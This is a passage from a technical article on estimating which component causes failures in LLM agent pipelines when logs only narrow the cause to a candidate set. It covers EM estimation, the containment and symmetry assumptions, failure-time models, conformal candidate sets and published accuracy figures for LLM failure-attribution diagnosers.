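The estimated shares also imply how often each item was missing from the log. The planner and retrieval caused about 82.2 of the 100 failures, and 30 of these were narrowed only to {planner, retrieval}, so the query was missing in about 36.5 percent of runs. Retrieval and the tool caused 68.5 failures, and 30 of these were narrowed only to {retrieval, tool}, so the page was missing in about 43.8 percent of runs. The log contained both items in only the remaining 19.7 percent.

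The ten known retrieval failures therefore represent about 10 / 0.197, or 51, retrieval failures in total. The planner's 20 known failures represent 20 / 0.635, or 31.5, and the tool's ten represent 10 / 0.562, or 17.8. Dropping the masked failures biases the estimates because it treats the other 40 as a random sample of all 100, although a planner failure was about three times as likely as a retrieval failure to be among them.

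Equal splitting is wrong for a different reason. It would be correct if the suspects in each set caused equally many failures overall, but it attributes 40 percent of failures to retrieval and 25 percent to the tool. EM removes this contradiction by repeating the split, each time using the shares from the previous round, until the shares stop changing.

The developers can check part of this reasoning against the software's logs of successful runs. If the query were missing from 10 percent of those logs instead of about 36 percent, they would have good reason to doubt the conditions behind the estimate.

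Even if all three conditions hold, 100 failures with this much masking are too few to firmly establish that retrieval causes more failures than the planner. The standard approximation gives a 95 percent margin of about 14 percentage points on retrieval's share, compared with about 10 if every cause were known. The margins for the planner and the tool are about 11 and 10 points. The counts are only 3.4 times as probable under the best-fitting shares as they are if the planner and retrieval each cause 40 percent of failures and the tool causes 20 percent, so a conventional significance test would not reject that tie. With the same proportions, it would take about 160 failures to rule out a tie at the usual 5 percent level.

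### Estimating the masking probabilities as well

If the developers doubt C2, they can audit some of the masked failures and estimate the masking probabilities from the results. *Estimating component-defect probability from masked system success/failure data* (1996) describes such a procedure. Craiu and Duchesne (2004), in *Inference based on the EM algorithm for the competing risks model*, extended EM to do this for data with failure times. The expectation step still divides each unaudited masked failure between its suspects, but in proportion to pⱼ Pr(c | j), or its equivalent for failure times. The maximization step re-estimates both the failure rates and the masking probabilities. The new estimate of Pr(c | j) is the number of failures attributed to j and reported as c, divided by the total number attributed to j.

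In Craiu and Duchesne's simulations, engineers audited each masked failure with a probability of 30 percent, and the algorithm typically converged in fewer than 20 rounds. Without any audit, it needed thousands. When there was no audit and the components' failure rates also stayed in a fixed proportion to one another over time, the data could not determine the answer, and the result depended on where the algorithm started. For such cases, they suggest adding an assumption such as symmetry. Data without failure times have the same problem, as in the earlier example with 11 unknowns and only six free counts. The estimate for the 100 failures needs no audit only because C2 supplies the missing information.

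### The probability of each suspect in one failure

The same quantities give the probability that a particular suspect caused a particular masked failure. Flehinger and colleagues call this the diagnostic probability. By Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a report given a cause into the probability of a cause given a report, it is

Pr(j | c) = pⱼ Pr(c | j) / Σ pₗ Pr(c | l), summed over l in c

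Craiu and Duchesne give this formula in a version that also allows for the time of failure. Under C2 the masking probabilities are equal and cancel:

Pr(j | c) = pⱼ / Σ pₗ, summed over l in c

For a failure with the candidate set {planner, retrieval}, the planner was therefore at fault with probability 0.315 / (0.315 + 0.507), or about 0.38, and retrieval with probability 0.62. For {retrieval, tool}, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.26. EM calculates these probabilities in its last expectation step, which assigns 0.38 of each {planner, retrieval} failure to the planner.

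C2 compares the probability of the same report under different causes. It does not imply that all the suspects in a set are equally likely to be the cause. In the assistant's logs, planner failures and retrieval failures each produce the report {planner, retrieval} 36.5 percent of the time, but retrieval is the more probable cause of such a report because it fails more often.

The figure of 0.62 is uncertain because the shares are uncertain. If the planner and retrieval each caused 40 percent of failures, which is possible given the counts, the probability would be 0.5.

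### Failure times

The method was developed for machines, where engineers usually know how long each ran before it failed. Miyakawa (1982), in *Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Data in Competing Risks Model*, estimated the failure rates of components from the lifetimes of whole systems in field use. In 1984 Miyakawa derived explicit formulas for the constant failure rates of two components, according to Lin, Usher and Guess in *Exact Maximum Likelihood Estimation Using Masked System Data* (1993). Usher and Hodgson (1988), in *Maximum likelihood analysis of component reliability using masked system life-test data*, allowed the cause to be narrowed to any subset of three components, but in general they could find the maximum of the likelihood only by repeated approximation. Guess, Usher and Hodgson clarified and extended the general likelihood in 1991.

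These papers assume that the system fails as soon as any one component fails (a series system) and that components fail independently. Agent pipelines may not meet either assumption. The hazard hⱼ(t) is component j's rate of failure at time t, given that it has survived until then. If a component has a hazard of 0.02 per hour, the chance that it fails in the next minute is about 0.02 / 60.

In a series system of independent components, the hazards add up. If three components have hazards of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 per hour, the system's hazard is 0.06 per hour. The probability that the system survives beyond time t, written R(t), depends on the total hazard accumulated up to then:

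R(t) = exp(−∫ Σ hⱼ(u) du), with u from 0 to t and the sum over all components

For component j to cause a failure at time t, the whole system must survive until t, and then j must fail. The probability density of this event is R(t) hⱼ(t). Multiplying by the masking probability and adding up the possible causes gives the same kind of sum as before, and C1 to C3 simplify it in the same way. A failure at time t with candidate set c contributes

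R(t) × Σ hⱼ(t), summed over j in c

The factor R(t) covers every component, including those outside the candidate set, because all of them survived until t. Only the suspects appear in the sum. C2 and C3 allow the masking probability to vary with the time of failure, as long as it is the same for every suspect at that time and does not depend on the unknown parameters of the hazards.

Some systems are still working when the observation ends. If a system has run until time τ without failing, its contribution is R(τ), with no candidate set. Leaving these systems out would make the components look less reliable than they are. *Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems* also covers failures whose exact time is unknown. If an inspection at time a found the system working and another at time b found it broken, the contribution is

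∫ R(t) × Σ hⱼ(t) dt, with t from a to b and the sum over j in c

For an agent, t could be the number of steps completed, and sums over steps would replace the integrals. This would be a new application of the method. The failure time would be the step where the failure originated, not the step where the symptom appeared. In the population run, the log showed only that the origin was step 1, 2 or 3, so the failure time would be known only to within that range. A run that ended at step 12 with a correct answer would count as a system that had not failed by the end of observation. So would a run that the developers stopped early for reasons unrelated to its chance of failing.

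Failure times can also help distinguish between suspects. If a failure occurs at time t, the probability that component j caused it is j's hazard at t divided by the sum of the suspects' hazards at t. Suppose retrieval has a hazard of 0.02 per step throughout a run, while the planner's rises from 0.01 at step 5 to 0.03 at step 40 because it has more and more text to track. For the candidate set {planner, retrieval}, the probability that the planner was the cause is 0.01 / 0.03, or one third, at step 5, and 0.03 / 0.05, or 0.6, at step 40.

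If all hazards are constant, the time of a failure gives no information about its cause. Towell, in *Statistical Inference for Series Systems from Masked Failure Time Data*, proves this and shows that the share of failures a component causes is its failure rate divided by the total rate. For a sample of failed systems, the average lifetime and the number of times each candidate set occurs contain all the information in the data about the rates. Towell (2026), in *Likelihood Models for Systems with Masked Component Cause of Failure*, provides software that fits this model and models with hazards that rise or fall over time.

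### Six systems with constant failure rates

*Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems* works through an example with six systems of three components each. Four of the systems failed, and two were still running when observation ended at time 5.

| System | Time | Outcome | Candidate set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | Failed | {1, 2} |
| 2 | 1.3 | Failed | {2} |
| 3 | 2.6 | Failed | {2, 3} |
| 4 | 3.7 | Failed | {1, 3} |
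| 5 | 5.0 | Still running | None |
| 6 | 5.0 | Still running | None |

Let λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ be the constant failure rates of the components. The six systems ran for 18.7 units of time in total, so the logarithm of the likelihood is

log L = −18.7(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃) + log(λ₁ + λ₂) + log λ₂ + log(λ₂ + λ₃) + log(λ₁ + λ₃)

Maximizing the logarithm of the likelihood is easier than maximizing the likelihood and gives the same estimates. The estimated rates are about 0.0385 for components 1 and 3 and 0.1370 for component 2.

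To see where these numbers come from, write each rate as the total rate Λ times a cause share, so that λⱼ = Λpⱼ. The expression then separates into two parts:

log L = [4 log Λ − 18.7Λ] + [log(p₁ + p₂) + log p₂ + log(p₂ + p₃) + log(p₁ + p₃)]

The first part depends only on the total rate, Λ. It is greatest at Λ = 4 / 18.7, or about 0.214, the number of failures divided by the total running time.

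The second part contains only the shares, and it has the same form as the likelihood for runs that simply succeed or fail. Swapping components 1 and 3 leaves it unchanged, so their shares are equal. If each is a, component 2's share is 1 − 2a, and the second part is the logarithm of (1 − a)² × (1 − 2a) × 2a. This is greatest when

8a² − 7a + 1 = 0

The solution between 0 and 1/2 is a = (7 − √17) / 16, or about 0.18. Components 1 and 3 therefore each have 18 percent of the total rate, and component 2 has 64 percent. Multiplying these shares by 0.214 gives the three rates.

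The candidate sets appear only in the second part. With constant rates, masking therefore affects how the estimate divides the total failure rate between components, but not the total. The estimated total would be 4 / 18.7 whether all four causes were known or none were. Likewise, if the assistant's 100 failures came from 1,000 runs, its failure rate is 10 percent, however much information about the causes is missing from the logs.

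This holds only if the masked failures stay in the data. Dropping the three masked systems would leave one failure in 11.3 units of running time, so the estimated total rate would fall from 0.214 to 0.088, with all of it assigned to component 2.

Four failures are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the example only illustrates the calculation. Lin and colleagues report a somewhat larger test on 30 simulated systems, each with three components whose true failure rate was 1. Ten of the 30 failures were masked, and three of those had all three components in the candidate set. The maximum likelihood estimates were 0.86, 0.99 and 1.11, which add up to 30 failures divided by the total running time of 10.13. Lin and colleagues put the uncertainty of the estimates at 20 percent or more, so the differences between them are not evidence that one component is worse than another.

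## Does the candidate set contain the true cause?

The likelihood for masked failures is valid only if the candidate set includes the true cause (the containment condition, C1). If a diagnoser leaves the cause out, the estimate attributes the failure to a component that did not cause it.

For machines, C1 often holds because of how engineers build the candidate set. They start with every part and remove those that pass a test, as in the circuit-board test described earlier, so the broken part stays in the set unless it passes. C1 can still be false, for example when a loose connection passes on the test bench and then fails again in use.

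An engineer can sometimes rule out part of an agent in the same way. In the population run, the engineer ruled out the calculator by checking its arithmetic. A planner is harder to rule out because there is no exact specification of a good search query, and the planner may write a different query when retested. An engineer who rules out the planner because its query looks reasonable is making a judgment that may be wrong.

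In most automated diagnosers, a language model reads the trace and names one component or step as the cause, rather than eliminating candidates. That answer is a candidate set with one member, so C1 holds only if the answer is right. Published accuracy figures for these diagnosers are therefore also estimates of how often C1 holds, provided that the benchmark's labels are correct.

### How often diagnosers name the right component

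In 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the failures in the Who&When dataset and tested three methods for identifying the responsible agent and the step where the mistake occurred. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it noticed, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The best average accuracy was 53.5 percent for identifying the agent and 14.2 percent for identifying the step.

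Those two figures come from different methods. Reading the whole log was best for finding the right agent, but on the shorter runs it found the right step only about 13 percent of the time, below the 19 percent expected from random guessing. Reading step by step was best for finding the right step but much worse for finding the right agent. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the right steps.

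A candidate set contains components, so a diagnoser that identifies the right component but the wrong step still satisfies C1, though it may have selected that component for the wrong reason. A diagnoser that always selected the most error-prone component would also often be right, but it would violate C1 in every failure that another component caused.

Incomplete logs explain some of the errors. In tests by Chen and colleagues, which also used GPT-4o, the main method named the right component in 66 percent of failures when it had full traces and in 54 percent when it had only the agents' outputs. Removing only the inputs reduced step accuracy from 30 to 19 percent, and removing only the description of the system reduced it to 23 percent. But even with full traces, the method named the wrong component in about a third of failures.

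Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When with a plain prompt. The best results were 67 percent for agents and 52 percent for steps on the short runs, and 82 percent for agents and 39 percent for steps on the long runs. No single model achieved all four. The long-run percentages are all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably had only 28 long runs.

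The same study suggests that models sometimes miss a cause even though they have processed the evidence for it. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the decisive step from the internal activations of small open models. With the best of three prompts, Qwen 7B identified the right step in 14 percent of the short runs, while a classifier using its activations identified it in 48 percent. Unlike the prompted model, the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so part of the gap may come from learning where errors usually occur.

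More elaborate methods improve accuracy further. In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a language model map which steps used the results of which earlier steps. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and chooses the decisive error. With GLM-5.2, this method identified the right agent in 72 percent of the Who&When failures and the right step in 53 percent. On 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, in which the benchmark's makers had planted the errors, it identified the right step in 80 percent. It identified the right agent in 85 percent of the 89 runs that tested this.

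| Test | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best of three methods | 54% | 14% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 66% | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues, short runs, best of five models | 67% | 52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, long runs, best of five models | 82% | 39% |
| Deng and colleagues, Who&When | 72% | 53% |
| Deng and colleagues, planted errors | 85% | 80% |

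Some of the remaining errors may be correct diagnoses scored against wrong labels, since DoVer found many Who&When labels uncertain. Labels for planted errors are more reliable, which may partly explain the higher accuracy on them, though planted errors may also be easier to spot. The highest accuracy on a reasonably large sample of natural failures is 72 percent, so a developer who used that diagnoser's answers as candidate sets should expect C1 to fail often.

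### Why the origin drops out

In *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a failure becomes visible somewhere other than where it began. They collected 307 failures of ten workflows on Dify and Coze, two platforms where users build agents by connecting ready-made blocks called nodes. All but 14 of the failures came from their own runs. Three annotators looked for the earliest decisive error in each failure.

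In 32 percent of the failures, the origin and the symptom were in different nodes. In more than 10 percent, they were over 40 percent of the workflow's length apart. The origin and the symptom were in different nodes more often when the failure began in a language-model or agent node (about 40 percent) or in a node that controls the order of work (45 percent).

A diagnoser that reported only the node where the failure showed would therefore violate C1 in about a third of these failures. It would do so most often for the nodes that reason and direct the work, which is what a planner does. Still, this crude rule would be right 68 percent of the time. The study's automated method was right 46 percent of the time from the records alone, and 66 percent of the time when it could also correct a suspected node and re-execute the workflow. (The comparison slightly favors the crude rule, which assumes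 that somebody already knows where the failure first showed.)

These distances are shorter than those Wang and colleagues estimated for multi-agent systems, where the median was two thirds of a run. Part of the gap is probably due to the difference in units, because a single node in a workflow can do work that a free-running agent spreads over many steps.

Late steps can also look worse than the error that led to them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and spends the following steps on failed attempts to recover. A diagnoser that rates each step separately may pick one of those attempts, because a failed attempt looks more like an error than a plausible click does. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination.

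One correction for contamination passes some of the suspicion attached to each step back to the earlier steps it drew on. Estimates of these connections come from a language model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each piece of text influences the next. On the short Who&When runs, the correction raised step accuracy from 39 to 48 percent. On the long runs and on two sets of failures from Chen and colleagues, it added only one to two points. Contamination may matter less there, or attention may be a poor guide to which steps depend on which.

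Decisive errors also tend to come early. In the four sets of runs just mentioned, the average position of the labelled step was 29 to 39 percent of the average run length. Early errors can be especially hard to find. For Magentic-One, one of the systems that Chen and colleagues studied, step accuracy was 8 percent for errors early in the run, 19 percent in the middle and 52 percent late. Chen and colleagues suggest that a poor plan may cause no visible trouble until later steps fail. If so, a diagnoser will tend to blame components that act late for errors made by components that act early.

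### Choosing a set large enough to contain the error

A diagnoser can satisfy C1 more often by naming more components. If it always names every component, C1 always holds, but every cause is fully masked. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing sets large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the steps of failed runs.

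Its simplest version rates each step separately. A language model gives every step a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The developers also need n earlier failures in which somebody has labelled the decisive step. For each of these, they calculate

sᵢ = 1 − (suspicion score of the labelled step)

so sᵢ is large when the model failed to suspect the right step. They then choose α, the share of failures in which they will accept a set without the labelled step. They sort the n values of sᵢ and take the one in position k as their threshold q, where

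k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a new failure, the set contains every step for which 1 minus the suspicion score is at most q.

Suppose there are 99 labelled failures and α is 0.2, so k is 80. If the new failure comes from the same population as the 99, its value of s is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (assuming no ties). It therefore has an 80 percent probability of being among the 80 smallest, and whenever it is, the labelled step is in the set. In general the probability is k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). A poor language model makes the sets larger but does not change the coverage.

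The steps in such a set can be scattered over a run. Feng and colleagues wanted consecutive steps, which are easier to debug, so they score each block of steps by adding up its suspicion scores and dividing by the number of steps in the run. Left filtration removes steps from the start of the run until the remaining block's score is at most the threshold. Right filtration applies the same rule but removes steps from the end. Two-way filtration keeps only the steps that both methods keep. For calibration, sᵢ becomes the lowest threshold at which the labelled step stays in the set, and the rest of the argument is the same.

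Suppose a run has six steps with suspicion scores of 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.26 for all three versions. Right filtration keeps steps 1 to 4, whose block score is 1.4 / 6, or 0.23. Adding step 5 would raise the score to 0.32, above the threshold. Left filtration keeps steps 3 to 6, with a score of 0.25, and two-way filtration keeps steps 3 and 4.

Both left and two-way filtration drop step 2, the most suspicious step in the run, because its high score takes the block over the threshold. Their candidate sets can therefore depend more on where errors usually occur than on the evidence in a particular trace. Results on one set of synthetic failures with mostly early errors fit this explanation. Right filtration removed 64 percent of the steps with a scoring model that did no better than random guessing, and 65 percent with a specially trained model that usually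 picked the right step. For the version that rates steps separately, the same change of model raised the share of steps removed from 21 to 78 percent.

As the theory predicted, every version's candidate sets contained the labelled step at least as often as its target on synthetic failures in mathematics problems. These results were averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. But the candidate sets were large on natural failures. With a target of 80 percent on Who&When, the best version, right filtration, removed only about 31 percent of the steps.

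To use these sets in the masked-cause likelihood, a developer would have to replace the steps in each set with the components that acted in them. The short Who&When runs average about nine turns and between three and four agents. Keeping 69 percent of such a run leaves about six turns, in which most of the agents will usually have acted. C1 would hold more often, but many of the candidate sets would be close to fully masked.

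### Three limits of the coverage guarantee

The 80 percent is an average over all failures. If the planner causes half of them, coverage could be 60 percent for its failures and 100 percent for the rest. Right filtration makes such differences likely, because a block that covers the first two thirds of a run cannot contain an error in the last third, and so would tend to omit components that act late, such as a monitor. When steps are rated separately, developers could set a different threshold for each component using only the failures it caused, but they would need enough labelled failures for every component, including those that rarely fail.

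The labelled failures must also resemble the new ones. If the developers change the planner's prompt or replace its language model, the old failures may no longer be representative, and the guarantee lapses until they have labelled new ones, which is slow. The annotators of Who&When spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures, or about 27 minutes each.

Finally, the guarantee applies to the label, which may not be the true cause. If 10 percent of labels are wrong, 80 percent coverage of the labels ensures only 70 percent coverage of the causes. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that labels for single steps are inherently ambiguous, because annotators usually cannot replace a step with a perfect action and regenerate the rest of the run. They avoid such labels by training a model on successful runs, then flagging the steps of a failed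 run that differ most from the patterns it learned.

Yeh and colleagues also use a conformal threshold, but they calibrate it on steps from successful runs. This limits how often the method flags a normal step, but not how often it misses the true cause, so it gives no assurance that C1 holds.

### What a missing cause does to the estimates

Wrong answers about individual failures would matter less for each cause's estimated share of failures if the errors canceled out. Some evidence suggests that they can. On the long Who&When runs, the three methods that Zhang and colleagues tested each found the right step less than 9 percent of the time, yet all three correctly identified which agent caused the most failures. But the errors will not cancel if most of them shift blame from early components to late ones.

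Suppose the research assistant has failed 1,000 times. The planner caused 500 of the failures, retrieval caused 300, and the tool that reads figures off the page caused 200. The logging software now always records the page but drops the query from a random half of the runs. The diagnoser is a fixed rule that reports {tool} whenever the right figure was on the page and the tool returned a different one.

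In 160 of the planner's failures, the planner requested the population of the metropolitan area instead of the town. The page listed both, and the tool returned the requested figure. For these failures, the rule reports {tool}, which omits the true cause, the planner. All the other reports contain the true cause.

| Candidate set | Caused by planner | Caused by retrieval | Caused by tool | Total |
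|---|---|---|---|---|
| {planner} | 170 | 0 | 0 | 170 |
| {retrieval} | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| {tool} | 160 | 0 | 200 | 360 |
| {planner, retrieval} | 170 | 150 | 0 | 320 |
| Total | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,000 |

The developers see only the last column. Maximum likelihood attributes 36 percent of the failures to the tool and divides the other 64 percent between the planner and retrieval in the ratio 170 to 150. This puts the planner's share at 34 percent, although it caused 50 percent. The tool therefore has the largest estimated share, although it caused the fewest failures.

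The developers can't detect the mistake from the candidate sets, because the expected counts would be exactly the same if the true shares were 34, 30 and 36 percent and the diagnoser never left out a cause. The estimate also implies that the query was missing in half of the runs, so a comparison with the logs of successful runs would not raise suspicion. Collecting more data would only make the developers more confident in the wrong estimate.

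An audit of the masked failures would also miss the 160 errors, which are all in single-member sets that developers would normally regard as solved. Auditors would find planner and retrieval failures in the {planner, retrieval} cases in the ratio 170 to 150, as the method had estimated.

### Adding an error term

The likelihood can allow for missing causes if it keeps the terms that C1 removed. Let εⱼ꜀ be the probability that a failure caused by component j leads to the report c, even though c does not contain j. Let εⱼ be the total over all such sets, which is the probability that the diagnoser leaves out j when j is the cause. If the symmetry condition holds among the correct reports, the probability of a set becomes

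Pr(c) = β꜀ Σ pⱼ(1 − εⱼ), summed over j in c, + Σ pⱼ εⱼ꜀, summed over j not in c

β꜀ is the probability of reporting c when the diagnosis is correct and the cause is in c. When every ε is zero, the formula is the same as the earlier one. It follows directly from the general sum over all causes, but no published study appears to have applied it to agents.

In the example, only the planner's failures are ever misreported. With ε as the probability that a planner failure appears as {tool}, and β as the probability that the query is missing, the four sets have these probabilities:

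Pr({planner}) = (1 − ε)(1 − β) p_P

Pr({retrieval}) = (1 − β) p_R

Pr({tool}) = p_T + ε p_P

Pr({planner, retrieval}) = β [(1 − ε) p_P + p_R]

There are four unknowns (two shares, β, and ε) but only three free counts. The counts fix (1 − ε) p_P at 0.34, so the planner's share is 0.34 / (1 − ε). That share is 34 percent if ε is 0 and 50 percent if ε is 0.32. If the planner caused every failure reported as {tool}, its share would be 70 percent. Every value from 34 to 70 percent fits the candidate sets equally well.

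An audit can determine whether candidate sets contain the true cause if it includes failures with only one suspect. An unaudited failure with candidate set c contributes Pr(c) to the likelihood. An audited failure contributes pⱼ Pr(c | j) instead, where j is the component the auditors found to be the cause. A failure with candidate set {tool} therefore contributes ε p_P if the auditors find that the planner caused it, and p_T if they find that the tool did.

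Say the auditors examine 100 of the 360 {tool} failures, chosen at random, and find the planner at fault in 44. The planner then caused about 44 percent of those 360 failures, or 15.8 percent of all failures. Adding this to the 34 percent gives the planner an estimated share of 49.8 percent, with a margin of about five percentage points. The estimate for ε is 0.32. At the pace of the Who&When annotators, this audit would take about 46 hours.

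The developers would not know in advance which reports were wrong, so they should sample from every kind of candidate set. Even if 100 audited reports all contained the true cause, the error rate could be as high as 3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

Developers can also estimate the error term by fault injection. They put a known fault into the planner many times, count how often the diagnoser's set omits the planner, and repeat this for each other component. This gives a separate ε for each component, including those that rarely fail in normal use. But planted faults may be easier to diagnose than natural ones. The method of Deng and colleagues found the right step for 80 percent of planted errors and only 53 percent of natural ones. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, but the gap gives reason to suspect that error rates measured on planted faults will be too low.

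## The symmetry assumption

The estimated shares can be badly wrong even if every candidate set contains the true cause. The likelihood for masked failures also depends on the symmetry condition (C2), which holds when a reported set is equally probable whichever of its members caused the failure.

C2 is about probabilities such as Pr({planner, retrieval} | planner). It is easily mistaken for the claim that all the suspects are equally likely to be the cause, which is about Pr(planner | {planner, retrieval}) and so also depends on how often each component fails. *Relaxed Candidate Set Models for Masked Data in Series Systems* (Towell, 2025) words C2 this mistaken way in its introduction, although its formal definition later in the paper is correct.

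### The Monty Hall problem

The Monty Hall problem shows the difference. A game show contestant picks one of three doors, one hiding a car and two hiding goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a door the contestant didn't pick to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch. Say the contestant picked door 1 and the host opens door 3. The car must be behind door 1 or door 2, so the host has in effect reported the candidate set {1, 2}.

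Many people conclude that the two doors are now equally likely. But if the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, and we can assume that he chooses at random. So

Pr({1, 2} | 1) = 1/2 and Pr({1, 2} | 2) = 1

The car was equally likely to be behind any door at the start, so by Bayes' rule the probability that it is behind door 2 is 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3. The contestant should switch.

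Here the "suspects" started out equally likely, but they end up not equally likely because C2 is false. In the research assistant's 100 failures, C2 was true, but the suspects were still not equally likely because retrieval failed more often than the planner.

The host can't satisfy C2 by changing how he chooses a door. Suppose he opens door 3 whenever he can. The report {1, 2} then has probability 1 whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, as C2 requires. But he now opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so the report {1, 3} has probability 0 if the car is behind door 1 and 1 if it is behind door 3. More generally, Grünwald and Halpern (2003) prove in *Updating Probabilities* that if there are only two possible reports and they overlap, C2 cannot hold for both unless the truth always lies in the overlap or never does.

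The same can happen with an agent. Suppose a diagnoser only ever reports {planner, retrieval} or {retrieval, tool}, and always includes the true cause. Every planner failure then leads to the first report and every tool failure to the second. C2 would require every retrieval failure to lead to both reports, which is impossible. If the developers used the standard likelihood anyway, attributing every failure to retrieval would maximize it, only because retrieval is in every set.

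Developers can check for this before they collect any data. Under C2, each possible set c has one masking probability β꜀, and for each component, the values of β꜀ for the sets that contain it must add up to 1. If no such values exist, C2 is false.

### Coarsening at random

Statisticians call data coarse when a record shows only that a value lies in some set. *Ignorability and Coarse Data* (Heitjan and Rubin, 1991) gives a general model that covers rounded, censored and missing values. It shows that an analyst can ignore how the coarsening came about if the data are coarsened at random and the parameters of the coarsening process are distinct from those of the data. For masked failures, these conditions correspond to C2 and the parameter-independence condition (C3).

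Partial-label learning has the same problem. It trains a classifier on examples that each have several possible labels, only one of which is right. If the wrong labels depend on the right one, a method that treats them as random can learn the wrong classes.

Candidate sets alone usually cannot show that C2 is false. Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that, with finitely many causes and sets, any frequencies of the sets are compatible with coarsening at random. Grünwald and Halpern reply that the frequencies may be compatible with it only if some component never fails. For example, the two overlapping reports fit C2 only if retrieval causes every failure or none.

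If each component is sometimes the only suspect, the maximum likelihood estimate under C2 gives every component a positive share and reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, whatever they are. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence for C2. Robins (2015) states the exact-fit theorem for missing data, under the similar condition that every case has some chance of a complete record.

The symmetry assumption can sometimes be tested when the data are continuous. Cator's *On the testability of the CAR assumption* shows that it restricts what current status data can look like. In such data, each subject is inspected once, and the inspection shows only whether an event has happened yet. For ordinary counts of candidate sets, developers need other evidence to test the assumption, such as an audit or the logs of successful runs.

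### One thousand failures

Suppose the planner causes 700 of 1,000 failures and retrieval causes 300. A failed search often leaves an error code or an empty result, so the engineer can identify retrieval as the cause in 80 percent of its failures. A bad plan reads much like a good one, so the engineer can identify the planner in only 20 percent of its failures. In the other cases, the engineer lists both components as possible causes.

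| Candidate set | Caused by planner | Caused by retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {planner} | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| {retrieval} | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| {planner, retrieval} | 560 | 60 | 620 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

C1 holds, but C2 doesn't, because the report {planner, retrieval} has probability 0.8 if the planner was the cause and 0.2 if retrieval was. Developers who assume C2 would estimate the planner's share as 140 / (140 + 240), or 37 percent, and repair retrieval first. The true share is 70 percent, far outside the usual 95 percent margin of about five percentage points.

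The error is even larger for individual failures. Under C2, the developers would estimate a 37 percent probability that the planner caused a given masked failure, although it actually caused 560 of the 620 masked failures, or 90 percent.

If the developers assume only C1, the planner caused at least the 140 failures attributed to it alone and at most those plus all 620 masked ones, so its share is between 14 and 76 percent. *Random partition masking model for censored and masked competing risks data* (Yu, Wong and colleagues, 2010) derives the same kind of interval for machines with two components. Observing more failures of the same kind would fix the ends of the interval more precisely but would not narrow it.

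Each value in the interval corresponds to an assumption about how much easier it is to identify one component's failures than the other's:

| Planner failures identified | Retrieval failures identified | Ratio of retrieval to planner | Planner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28% | 0.28 | 14% |
| 38% | 38% | 1 (C2) | 37% |
| 26% | 52% | 2 | 54% |
| 20% | 80% | 4 | 70% |
| 18% | 100% | 5.4 | 76% |

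Every row fits the three counts. The planner causes more than half of the failures if retrieval's failures are more than about 1.7 times as easy to identify as the planner's. The developers may be able to judge whether retrieval's failures are that much easier to identify, even if they could not have guessed the shares directly.

### Diagnosers that satisfy C2

One kind of diagnoser always satisfies C2. It divides the components into groups that do not overlap, without regard to the cause, and reports the group that contains the cause. It can also choose at random among several such divisions, called partitions. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, compare this to choosing a sensor at random. The assistant's logging software, which randomly left out the query or the page, worked this way:

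| Missing from the log | Possible candidate sets |
|---|---|
| Nothing | {planner}, {retrieval}, {tool} |
| Query | {planner, retrieval}, {tool} |
| Page | {planner}, {retrieval, tool} |

A fixed checklist also produces a partition if its tests are reliable. An engineer might test the calculator, test retrieval only if the calculator passes, and then stop. The possible reports are {calculator}, {retrieval} and a set of everything else. Although the second test depends on the result of the first, C2 holds because the sets do not overlap.

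C2 also holds when the suspects are hidden inside one service. If a search company's service rewrites each query and then ranks the pages, a customer who receives the wrong page will name both functions, whichever was at fault. *Masked Causes of Failure in Series Systems* gives similar examples from industry. Aircraft technicians replace a whole unit without finding the faulty part, and an alarm may report a fault at a pumping station without showing whether the motor, the valve or the seal failed.

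C2 can hold without partitions, but only if the probabilities match. Suppose a diagnoser always names the true cause and one of the other two components, chosen by a fair coin toss. It then reports each pair with probability 1/2 whichever member is the true cause, so C2 holds. If it instead names retrieval alongside the planner in 70 percent of planner failures, but names the planner alongside retrieval in only 50 percent of retrieval failures, C2 does not hold for {planner, retrieval}.

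Jaeger (2011), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, argues that random partitions are the only symmetric procedures that are robust, meaning that they stay symmetric when the frequencies of their random choices change. Gill and Grünwald disagree with this definition because they consider a fair coin a natural object that needs no tuning, but they too expect other symmetric procedures to be very rare in practice. A language model's choice of extra suspects is not much like a fair coin, so without evidence there is little reason to expect it to satisfy C2.

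### Diagnosers that do not

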